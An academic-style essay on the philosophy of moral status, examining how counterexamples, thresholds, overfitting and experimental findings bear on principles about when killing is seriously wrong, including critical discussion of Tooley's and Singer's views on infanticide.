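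Effects can even make it seriously wrong to kill something that has no moral status. Suppose a laboratory keeps the only culture of a bacterium that produces a drug against an epidemic. A technician who knows this pours bleach into the flask, and thousands of patients die. She has done something at least as bad as murder, but she hasn't wronged the bacteria. This case refutes the literal claim that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim is rational, or conscious, or human. But people who make such claims mean that the killing is wrong for the victim's own sake, so nobody would regard the case as a serious objection. Korman's case of a newborn whom nobody knows about is a better counterexample because it removes the relationships and the effects.

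Kant's view of animals depends on the same distinction. He thought they have no moral status, but that we should avoid cruelty to them because it could make us crueller to one another. One could defend full protection for all human beings in a similar way. If people were free to decide how much mental ability a human being needs for full status, some would set the level too high and mistreat people who have it. A simple rule that covers every human being prevents this. That may be a good reason to adopt the rule, but the reason is to protect people whom others might wrongly exclude, and it doesn't show that everyone the rule covers has full status.

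Killing can also be permissible even when the victim has full moral status. You may kill a man who is about to stab you if you have no other way to survive. He still has his moral status, because killing him after you had disarmed him would be murder. In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) calls factors such as the victim's guilt or consent "defeaters", because they can cancel or weaken the usual objection to killing.

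The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a track where it will kill one. Most readers think she may turn it, though Thomson, who made the bystander version famous, later argued that she may not. If most readers are right, the bystander may kill someone who has the same moral status as the five, has done nothing wrong and hasn't consented.

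The fact that we may kill something therefore shows that it lacks full moral status only if nothing else explains why we may kill it. The inference is safe for grass but not for Emm, because Thomson grants her full moral status for the sake of argument and still defends abortion. Even a conclusive proof that Taylor may have an abortion wouldn't settle Emm's moral status.

### Features that matter only in combination

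A feature that isn't enough by itself may still contribute to moral status. To try to show that a feature contributes nothing, philosophers have often compared two cases that differ only in that feature. In a 1975 example, James Rachels describes two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

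Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this kind of argument. It assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan thinks this in turn assumes that we find out how good or bad an act is by adding up separate contributions from each factor. He asks why the factors should combine by addition and not in some other way, such as multiplication. Let a and b be two factors that affect how wrong an act is:

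- Addition: wrongness = a + b
- Multiplication: wrongness = a × b

Suppose b rises from 1 to 2. If the factors add, the act becomes worse by 1, whatever the value of a. If they multiply, it becomes worse by a, so the change is large when a is large and zero when a is 0. In that case, someone who tested b only where a is 0 would wrongly conclude that b never matters.

Kagan also points out that another pair of cases might give the opposite result. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill offers pairs in which killing seems worse than letting die, and infers that either his readers' intuitions or those of Rachels's readers must be mistaken. If Kagan is right, both sets of intuitions could be correct, because the difference between killing and letting die might matter in some circumstances and not in others.

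Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks the additive fallacy is narrower than Kagan suggests. He discusses the Kantian view that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous but worse if he is vicious, so no single value for happiness fits both cases. We can still add values if we treat "happy if virtuous" and "happy if vicious" as separate parts, each with its own value. Brown suggests calling the mistake the "naive" additive fallacy. But his proposal doesn't rescue arguments like Rachels's, which work only if a factor makes the same difference everywhere.

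Marquis makes this kind of comparison when he varies a patient's past and infers that only her future explains why killing her is wrong. His cases are good evidence that the *quality* of her past doesn't matter. But they don't rule out that her future counts only if she has already been conscious, because every patient in them has been.

Jonathan Dancy's idea of an *enabling condition* helps to describe this possibility. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house. Your promise is a reason to help him. If he had forced you to promise at gunpoint, the promise would have given you no reason, but the fact that he didn't force you isn't a further reason to help. The absence of force is an enabling condition because it allows the promise to be a reason without being a reason itself. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a related question about inequality. Derek Parfit suggested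 that inequality doesn't make an outcome worse if it arises only because extra people exist whose lives are worth living. Inequality might therefore count against some outcomes and not others, depending on how it came about.

Steinbock's view of potential has a similar structure, since she treats consciousness as an enabling condition for potential to count. If she is right, even a clear case where it is fine to kill a potential person would show only that potential isn't enough by itself.

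Frances Kamm argues that a property "can behave differently in one context than in another". This could become an excuse for ignoring every counterexample. *Off Her Trolley?* (Norcross 2008) argues that anyone can say a feature matters in some cases and not others, but the claim is unconvincing without an explanation. For example, Rachels's two cases comparing killing with letting die both take place in bathrooms, and it would be ridiculous to reply that killing might be worse in other rooms.

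Someone who thinks that human DNA matters in embryos but not in skin cells has to say why. She could answer that an embryo is a whole organism and a skin cell is not, which at least identifies a difference between them. If she says only that DNA matters except in skin cells, she has repeated her view without giving a reason for it.

### Several grounds and lower degrees of status

A case that shows a feature isn't *necessary* for moral status leaves even more unproved, because the feature might still be one of several grounds. Suppose that Chalmers's Vulcan has full moral status because she can reason, although she can't feel pleasure or pain, and that a newborn has full status because she can feel and will grow up. If each ability is a ground of status, it may seem that an ordinary adult, who can both reason and feel, should matter more than the Vulcan.

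Jaworska and Tannenbaum note that some philosophers accept this sort of conclusion, while those who believe in a fixed highest status have to explain why a second ground adds nothing. The grounds could be like concert tickets, where either of two tickets gets you into the hall and having both gets you no further in. This comparison shows how full status could have several grounds without coming in further degrees, but it gives no independent reason to think that it does.

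Other principles fail as grounds for serious wrongness but hold for something weaker. Being able to feel doesn't make it seriously wrong to kill a mouse, but it may give the mouse a lower moral status than a person's. We might have the same kinds of reasons not to harm the mouse as we have not to harm a person, only weaker, or we might have fewer kinds. A farmer, for example, doesn't have to share food *fairly* between his cows and his chickens. A chicken might also be protected against pain but not against being killed, in which case we couldn't detect its status with tests about killing.

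In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum argue that every sentient being's interests count equally with anyone else's similar interests, so causing a mouse moderate pain is as bad as causing a person the same amount of pain. But they think only some beings have rights that protect them from being sacrificed for a greater good. On their view, persons have rights because they understand their lives as continuing stories. Beings with a simpler awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights, and those with no self-awareness have none, at least to a first approximation. Someone who accepts this view can agree that killing a mouse is nowhere near as bad as murder and still hold that its pain matters as much as a person's similar pain.

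### Arguments by elimination

It is natural to suppose that if several proposed grounds fail and one survives, the survivor must be the right one. The form of this argument is valid:

1. The ground of full moral status is A, B, C or D.
2. It isn't A, B or C.
3. So it is D.

Counterexamples can support the second premise, but they can't show that the list in the first premise is complete. Suppose that, before any testing, you give each of the four features a 20% chance of being the ground, and the same chance to something not on the list. If you then rule out A, B and C, the chance that the ground is D rises to 50%, and so does the chance that it is something not on the list.

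Philosophers do propose new grounds of moral status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum published their proposal about incomplete abilities in 2014, long after philosophers had set out the main problems for the older theories. The proposal may be wrong, but anyone who had earlier accepted the last remaining theory by elimination would have done so without considering it.

A list of single features also leaves out combinations. Life, human DNA, a heartbeat, being unattached to another body and consciousness form 26 combinations of two or more. It is hard to find a clear counterexample to the claim that all five together are sufficient for full moral status, since beings that have all five are normally conscious humans. But hardly anyone thinks this combination explains why killing them is wrong, because conjoined twins and people with artificial hearts matter just as much.

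An argument about equality illustrates both the appeal of elimination and its risks. McMahan imagines soldiers who massacre a village. One shoots Bright, who is clever and cheerful, and another shoots Dull, who is slower and gloomier. Bright probably loses a better life, but the two killings seem equally wrong. This fits his view that, other things being equal, all killings of persons are equally wrong. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, argues against this view:

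1. Killing someone a month before she would have died anyway is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for that last month.
2. Knocking someone unconscious for the last month of her life is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for a month in the middle of it.
3. If all killings of persons are equally wrong, killing someone who has a month left is as wrong as killing someone who has fifty good years left.
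4. So if all killings of persons are equally wrong, killing someone who has fifty good years left is only as wrong as knocking someone unconscious for a month.

The result is absurd, so Karhu rejects the view that all such killings are equally wrong. He defends the first premise by elimination. If killing someone were worse than knocking her out until her death, that would have to be because killing causes death. Death is either the end of a person's existence or the end of her vital bodily functions. Karhu argues that causing either of these does not make the act worse, so killing is no worse than knocking her out until her death.

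Kamm would reject this because she thinks ending someone's existence against his will is part of what makes killing wrong. Another critic might accept both eliminations but look for a further difference between the acts, or suggest that the two kinds of ending make killing worse only when combined. Karhu thinks his list covers every plausible definition of death, and he may well be right. But that is a claim about definitions, so the judgement that the two killings in the village are equally wrong can't prove or disprove it.

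### Where a threshold lies

Reasoning and self-awareness come in degrees, so someone who has identified the right feature must still say how much of it is enough. Clear cases set only rough limits. Most people agree that a mouse reasons too little to have full moral status on that basis and that an ordinary adult reasons more than enough, just as they agree that three is too young to vote and thirty is old enough. Finding the exact line requires judging the cases in between, which people disagree about.

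*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that a threshold for full moral status would seem arbitrary even if we knew where it was. Suppose that full moral status requires some mental ability to degree 5. A being with very slightly less of the ability hardly differs from one that just qualifies, so it seems arbitrary that only one has full status. Chemistry explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, and the rule about the pass mark explains why a student passes an exam. Neither kind of explanation seems to work for moral status. No law of nature determines where it begins, and if social convention did, a prejudiced society could draw the line to exclude disabled people.

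A common reply is that the threshold is vague, like the point at which someone becomes tall. The paper answers that a vague zone has edges of its own, so one being would fall just inside it and another just outside, although they hardly differed. A defender could say that the edges are vague too, since nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes a borderline case of being tall. The paper's second objection is harder to answer. Vagueness is harmless when a parent tells a child to play outside until dark, but it is much harder to accept when a being's life depends on which side of the line it falls.

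Kagan has suggested that any degree of autonomy gives a being some rights, and that more autonomy gives it stronger ones. This avoids having to choose a higher level at which rights begin, but it implies that some human adults have stronger rights than others. One could say instead that every being with any autonomy has equal status. But then a creature imagined by Richard Arneson, which makes only three simple choices in its life, such as to have lunch now, would be our equal.

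The paper concludes that we can't avoid arbitrary thresholds, so crossing one should make only a moderate difference. Suppose the threshold is at degree 5, and a dolphin has the relevant ability to degree 4, a three-year-old child to degree 6 and an adult to degree 10. We have no principled reason to put the threshold at 5 rather than 4 or 6, so the child's interests shouldn't count for much more than the dolphin's. If the adult and the child are equals, the adult's interests shouldn't count for much more than the dolphin's either.

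Many readers will doubt any theory about thresholds before they doubt that a three-year-old is an adult's moral equal and matters far more than a dolphin. They can reverse the argument and infer that full moral status doesn't depend on the degree of a mental ability. The paper allows that some features might "click" into place when simpler ones combine in the right way, and describes this as more plausible for consciousness than for reasoning or autonomy. Consciousness may therefore have a starting point that isn't arbitrary, even though scientists disagree widely about when in development it comes.

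### Doing without the concept of moral status

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for the ground of moral status. Benjamin Sachs argues in *The Status of Moral Status* (2011) that whatever we say in terms of moral status we can say more clearly in other words, and that we should stop using the term. Horta (2017) goes further, arguing that the concept distorts our understanding of how to treat different individuals in different circumstances. In a 2019 talk, Ingmar Persson also recommended giving it up, because he thinks we need the more basic notion of moral significance instead.

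A hospital case shows why the concept of moral status might mislead. An adult and a seven-year-old both refuse a life-saving operation. They have equal moral status on the common view, but the surgeon may operate on the child and not on the adult, because only the adult can decide for herself. Knowing that they have equal status doesn't tell the surgeon what to do. Perhaps the capacity for pain explains why we shouldn't hurt someone, the ability to make decisions explains why we shouldn't overrule her, and something else explains why we shouldn't kill her. If so, moral status may have no single ground.

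DeGrazia and Millum accept that we could replace the term "moral status". Instead of saying that dogs have moral status, we could say that we have obligations about how to treat dogs, based on the dogs' own interests. They keep the term because it is shorter and captures the idea that a being matters in itself, not just for its usefulness to others. They deny that we could talk about rights instead, since on their view some beings matter morally but have no rights.

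Sachs may still be right that the longer wording is clearer, especially when people have different kinds of treatment in mind. But most of the tests would still work with that wording, because they are directly about killing. Giving up the term also wouldn't solve the problem of thresholds. As *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out, anyone who says that we have obligations to beings with enough of some feature must still say how much is enough.

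## How far judgements about cases can be trusted

The judgements about cases that philosophers use to test principles about killing could be wrong. Someone who is sure of a principle can keep it and reject the judgement that conflicts with it. Moti Mizrahi argues that a counterexample therefore never refutes a theory by itself, but shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that our intuitive judgements about hypothetical cases are a good guide to the truth.

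Probabilities make the choice clearer. Let P be the principle that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim is self-aware, and let V be the verdict that killing a newborn is seriously wrong. If newborns aren't self-aware, P and V can't both be true, so a consistent person's confidence in the two can't add up to more than 100%:

Pr(P) + Pr(V) ≤ 1

Someone who is 95% sure of the verdict can be at most 5% sure of the principle, and the reverse is equally true.

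### Accepting infanticide

Tooley trusted the principle more than the verdict. He based his view that newborns have no right to life on a claim about rights in general. If you own a car and ask me to destroy it, I don't violate your right to it by doing so, which suggests that the duties that go with a right depend on what its owner wants. Simplified, his argument is:

1. A being has a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it.
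2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A being can want this only if it has the concept of such a continuing subject.
4. Newborns don't have this concept.
5. So newborns have no right to life.

A being without a right to life could still have other rights. Tooley thought it seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not to kill it, so kittens may have a right not to suffer without having a right to life.

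He compared the usual horror at infanticide with reactions to incest and cannibalism, and with earlier generations' reactions to masturbation. When philosophers dismiss infanticide without argument, he wrote, we may reasonably suspect that they are expressing a taboo. The suspicion is fair, but infanticide, unlike masturbation, at least plausibly has a victim.

Tooley's first premise also faces apparent counterexamples. A trustee who steals a baby's inheritance seems to violate the baby's rights, although the baby can't want money. Tooley could answer that the trustee wrongs the older child, who will want it. That may be right, but the premise then needs a defence, although it was supposed to be secure enough to overturn the verdict about newborns.

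Peter Singer similarly argued in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that killing a newborn is not in itself as bad as killing a person who wants to go on living, though he would allow infanticide only under strict conditions, largely because of its effects on other people. He thinks our feelings about babies mislead us because babies are small, helpless and sometimes cute. He pointed out that baby seals are cute too, and that this doesn't make them more important than gorillas. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), he argued more generally that many of our moral reactions are products of evolution and deserve little weight as evidence.

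### Reflective equilibrium

The usual account of when one may reject a judgement about a case comes from John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium". You begin with the judgements you make when you are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you find less credible, and no principle or judgement is exempt. You continue until your judgements and principles fit together.

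In the wider version of the method, you also take account of relevant theories from outside ethics. If you learned that newborns have no experiences, or that your reaction to a case depended on the order in which you heard the facts, you might have to adjust again.

On this account, Tooley was entitled to reject a common verdict to keep a principle. But two careful people can start with different convictions and both reach equilibrium, one believing that embryos have full moral status and the other that even newborns lack it. Richard Brandt objected that making your prejudices consistent doesn't make them credible. Rawls's defenders can reply that we can only begin with what seems true to us after careful thought. That is a good reply to someone who demands a method without moral assumptions, but it doesn't settle how much weight a verdict should have against a simple and powerful theory.

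### Weatherson on keeping a simple theory

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that philosophers often give judgements about cases too much weight. His main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and conclude that it is three o'clock. Your belief is true and justified, but most people would say you don't *know* the time. After Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, most philosophers gave up the theory. Weatherson points out that ethicists are usually slower to reject a theory. Utilitarians admit that punishing an innocent person seems wrong even when it would do the most good, but few of their opponents think that one such case is enough to refute utilitarianism.

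Weatherson proposes four tests for a theory. It should agree with our intuitions about cases, avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences such as arbitrary distinctions, use concepts that matter theoretically, and be simple. A theory that does poorly on the first test might still do best overall. He compares this with learning that whales aren't fish. People had grouped animals by whether they lived in water, which turned out not to be the most important similarity.

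He says, however, that a theory may be "reformist" but not "revolutionary", so one that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false. Stronger intuitions count for more, and many people give less weight to fantastic cases. A counterexample also does less damage to a theory if its defenders can explain why we would have the mistaken intuition.

The principle that it is seriously wrong to kill anything alive is very simple, but it is revolutionary because it conflicts with our judgements about almost every plant, microbe and insect. Tooley's principle matches our usual judgements about grass, oysters and ordinary adults, and differs mainly on infants and some people with severe impairments. That makes it only reformist, judged by the number of kinds of case where it differs. However, the belief that killing newborns is seriously wrong is among the strongest moral convictions people have,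 and Weatherson doesn't say how to weigh one very strong intuition against many weaker ones.

Part of his argument is also hard to transfer to ethics. He thinks a word like "knows" tends to refer to something fairly simple and significant, even if speakers are then wrong about some cases. It is less obvious that whatever makes killing wrong must be simple.

Weatherson ends with a better way to use a counterexample, which he credits to the philosopher Peter Klein. Gettier's cases may show that "justified true belief" lumps together two different things, beliefs that are true by coincidence and beliefs that aren't. This would count against the theory even for someone who distrusts intuitions. The case of grass works the same way, because it shows that "alive" covers both beings to whom things can matter and beings to whom nothing does. A defender of the principle would have to explain why that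 difference is unimportant.

### Williamson on unreliable rules of thumb

Timothy Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) is about what goes wrong when philosophers treat verdicts about cases as data that every theory must fit. In *Heuristics* (2023), a draft of the first chapter, he warns of "fool's counterexamples", which are as convincing at first sight as fool's gold. He says they come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful but sometimes give the wrong answer.

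One heuristic is that small changes don't matter. In Williamson's example, Mary is in London when a man whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. If we are asked where she slapped him, we say London, because we assume that one step hasn't taken her out of the city. This assumption is nearly always correct, but if we applied it to every step of a walk to Edinburgh, we would conclude that she was still in London when she arrived.

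The same habit may affect how people think about pregnancy. It seems that one day can't make the difference between a being we may kill and one we may not. Someone who starts with a newborn and repeats this thought day by day, about 266 times, will conclude that a fertilized egg has full moral status, while someone who works forwards from the egg will conclude that a newborn has none. Since the same reasoning supports both conclusions equally well, it is poor evidence for either. Tooley recognised that careful opponents of abortion don't argue like this. They ask what morally relevant difference there is between the newborn and the earlier stage, which still needs an answer.

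Williamson believes that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not being bald. Greco (2025) calls him a "paradigmatic bullet biter" in *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a review of his book.

Another heuristic is to add up reasons like weights on a scale. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 12 at random. A reliable friend tells you it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, which makes it 75% likely to be even. Another reliable friend tells you it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which on its own also makes it 75% likely to be even. But only 7 is on both lists, so the two reports together prove that the number is odd, though each is a good reason to bet on "even". Kagan's warning about adding up morally relevant factors therefore applies to evidence too.

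### Overfitting a principle about killing

Even if each of our verdicts is probably correct, a long list of them probably contains a mistake. If twenty verdicts each have a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A theory that fits all twenty therefore probably fits at least one mistaken verdict.

Scientists call this problem "overfitting". Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, explains that one can always draw a curve through n measurements by using an equation with n adjustable numbers, but that such a curve usually predicts new measurements badly. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and someone measures y correctly three times and then records 5 instead of 4. The equation y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/6 fits all four measurements exactly, but its later predictions are far off:

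| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Curve that fits the first four measurements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

A straight line would have missed one measurement, and the miss would have alerted the scientist to a possible error.

Philosophers overfit when they patch a principle after every counterexample. If a case shows that a condition isn't sufficient, they add an "and", and if it shows that a condition isn't necessary, they add an "or". Williamson compares this to the way ancient astronomers added epicycles whenever a planet was in the wrong place. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he complains that philosophers treat such complications as if they cost nothing. A principle about killing might develop like this:

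| Killing is seriously wrong if and only if the victim is … | Case that prompts the next patch |
|---|---|
| alive | grass |
| alive and has human DNA | a skin cell |
| a human organism | an intelligent Martian |
| a human organism, or able to reason | a permanently unconscious patient |
| a human organism that can have experiences, or able to reason | Ben, who will wake in two months |
| a human organism that can have experiences or will recover that ability, or able to reason | Ada, who has never been conscious |

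The early changes to the principle respond to verdicts that almost everyone accepts, but the later changes rest on more doubtful ones. People disagree about the permanently unconscious patient, and if the verdict that prompted that change is mistaken, the next versions of the principle all keep the mistake. Weatherson and Williamson would both advise looking for a simpler principle, even if it has a few unwelcome implications.

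Marquis's principle about the loss of a valuable future is a good candidate, because its single condition gives the usual verdicts about everything in the table from the grass to Ben. But McMahan's theory gives the same verdicts with only one more factor, the strength of someone's psychological connection to her future, and the two theories differ about embryos and newborns. Simplicity is also hard to measure, because the short phrase "a future like ours" doesn't specify which futures are enough like ours. Williamson admits that counting adjustable parts is only a rough guide, since mathematicians can encode any number of parameters in one.

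He also doesn't think we should save every simple theory by blaming a heuristic. He says that anyone who defends the old theory of knowledge this way would have to identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces the verdict, and explain why the theory is still correct. Singer's explanation of our feelings about newborns meets the first two demands fairly well, since adults do respond warmly to large eyes and round faces, in puppies as well as babies. But it has trouble with the third, because if cuteness produced the verdict, we would expect people to think that killing a puppy is about as bad as killing a baby, and hardly anyone does.

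### Experiments on moral judgement

Psychologists and experimental philosophers have studied what produces such verdicts. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) conclude from a series of experiments that people without philosophical training judge moral standing by two separate cues. One is "Experience", the capacity for pleasure and pain, and the other is "Agency", the complexity of a being's thought and way of life. Theriault and Young (2014) explain that earlier research had linked moral standing almost entirely to Experience.

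Sytsma and Machery suggest that the two cues also explain why philosophers have divided into two traditions, one emphasising feeling and the other thought. If so, a philosopher's theory gains less support from agreeing with ordinary verdicts, because both may come from the same cue. But we would expect the same pattern if thought and feeling both mattered, so the finding doesn't show that either cue is misleading.

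Most research on these judgements has studied Western participants. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) compares six countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. It describes existing evidence as mixed on whether people judge moral standing mainly by sentience. If people in all six countries judged alike, their judgements would be less likely to reflect a single culture, but they could still all be mistaken.

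A victim's species affects people's moral judgements in its own right. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that people thought it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. This was partly because they thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But the difference remained when the researchers described the animals as having greater mental abilities and a greater capacity to suffer than some humans, and when participants felt more socially connected to the animals.

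This is good evidence that people protect humans partly for reasons other than their minds. *Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) lists features that philosophers cite to justify giving humans priority, including self-consciousness and moral agency. These features may justify that priority even if they don't fully explain most people's verdicts. Singer will take the 2020 result as evidence of prejudice, while someone who shares Bernard Williams's view will see it as ordinary loyalty to fellow humans, and the experiment can't show which is right. Participants may also have kept picturing an ordinary pig after reading that it was cleverer than some humans.

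Other findings give more specific reasons for caution. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people tended to rank animals by likeability when thinking emotionally and by moral status when thinking deliberately. That supports Rawls's advice to start with calm judgements. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (2024) reports that vegetarians and vegans tend to credit animals with more mental ability and higher moral standing than meat-eaters do, even animals that people often dislike. Eating meat may lead people to underestimate animals, or people who already think highly of animals may stop eating them. We can't tell which from the correlation alone. But if someone's diet might affect her judgement about a mouse, we have less reason to trust that judgement.

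*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) describes an experiment that varied eleven features of imaginary AI systems at once to estimate how much each affected people's moral concern. A human-like body had one of the largest effects. It is hard to see why a body's shape should matter morally, though participants may have taken it as a sign of an inner life. This effect is another reason to be careful with judgements about machines that think but have no experiences.

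### Far-fetched cases

Psychologists and philosophers sometimes ask about imaginary aliens because an invented species can separate intelligence, feeling and a human body, which usually go together on Earth. In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, Elster (2011) considers two objections to using such cases to test moral principles.

Someone who says that killing is wrong *because* the victim is human is making a claim about what matters, and that claim has implications for intelligent Martians whether or not any exist. One objection is that cases from other worlds are irrelevant because moral principles are meant to guide action in this one. Elster thinks this objection is seriously flawed. It would be fair from someone who only wanted a practical rule for living among humans.

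Elster accepts the other objection, that we can't apply our moral competence to outlandish cases. He thinks we fail to imagine such cases properly, and we can't judge a case we haven't properly imagined. He doesn't think this competence works only for the real world.

If Elster is right, a case can be impossible and still be good evidence. No crew of doctors could shrink to microscopic size, but we can easily imagine what they would lose if someone killed them, because they are otherwise ordinary people. Ada is much harder to imagine, although her case is less far-fetched. The Superchimp case takes less imagination than it seems to, because we don't have to picture a world full of talking apes to doubt that their existence would change an ordinary chimpanzee's status.

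Elster's point also helps explain why the case of the sleeping adult is better evidence than almost any imagined species. Everyone who judges the sleeper has the same familiar facts in mind, but it is often unclear what someone judging an alien has assumed. Two readers who disagree about whether one may kill a zombie may have imagined different beings.

A far-fetched case can still be useful if it leads to an argument that doesn't depend on our reaction to it. The impaired Martian, for example, raises the question of why a human with the same abilities should have a higher status, and even someone with no firm opinion about Martians has to answer it.

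### Verdicts that are hard to give up

Weatherson reports an argument from the philosopher Robert Cummins that might lead us to distrust all these verdicts. Cummins compares intuition with Galileo's telescope, which people could check by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then walking over to look at them. He argues that we have no similar way to check our intuitions. Ernest Sosa replied that we can't check perception as a whole either, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Weatherson thinks the cases differ, because we can at least check sight against touch.

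But someone who distrusts every judgement about cases will also lose much of the support for principles. Tooley's own analysis of rights depends on our agreeing that I don't violate your right to your property if you ask me to destroy it. Williamson likewise thinks it would be melodramatic to give up on philosophical knowledge because heuristics sometimes fail. We should look for errors in particular judgements instead.

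The judgement that it is wrong to kill people in their sleep survives such a search. We may well condemn these killings only because we all have to sleep and are afraid of being killed ourselves, but we fear this because we would lose our lives, and that loss is a good reason to think the killing wrong. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying that he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in their arguments. We can likewise be more certain that it is wrong to stab a sleeping woman than of any premise in an argument for a theory that permits it.

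The verdict about grass is easier to suspect, because we all benefit from killing plants. For thousands of years, many people thought slavery was acceptable, and those who profited from it had a motive to think so. But Tooley points out that most people would accept a principle that condemns slavery, which is that nobody who has experiences, can think and speak, and has harmed no one should be a slave. No comparable principle condemns mowing a lawn as murder. The verdict also doesn't seem to depend on self-interest, since a person who lived entirely on synthetic food would have no more reason to think gardeners are murderers.

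The judgement about the mouse is less secure than the other two, because mice do have experiences and people have a strong interest in believing that it is permissible to kill animals. Even so, someone could decide that killing a mouse is much worse than most people believe and still think it far less bad than killing a person.

The verdict that killing a newborn is seriously wrong is less secure than the one about sleepers, because some societies have practised infanticide and a few philosophers have defended it after careful thought. But the verdict doesn't depend on a far-fetched scenario, and neither taboo nor the cuteness of babies explains it well. Tooley's argument rests on the premise that a being can have a right only to what it is capable of wanting. Most people who read the argument remain far more confident that killing a healthy newborn is seriously wrong than that this premise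 is true, and they are entitled to reject the premise.
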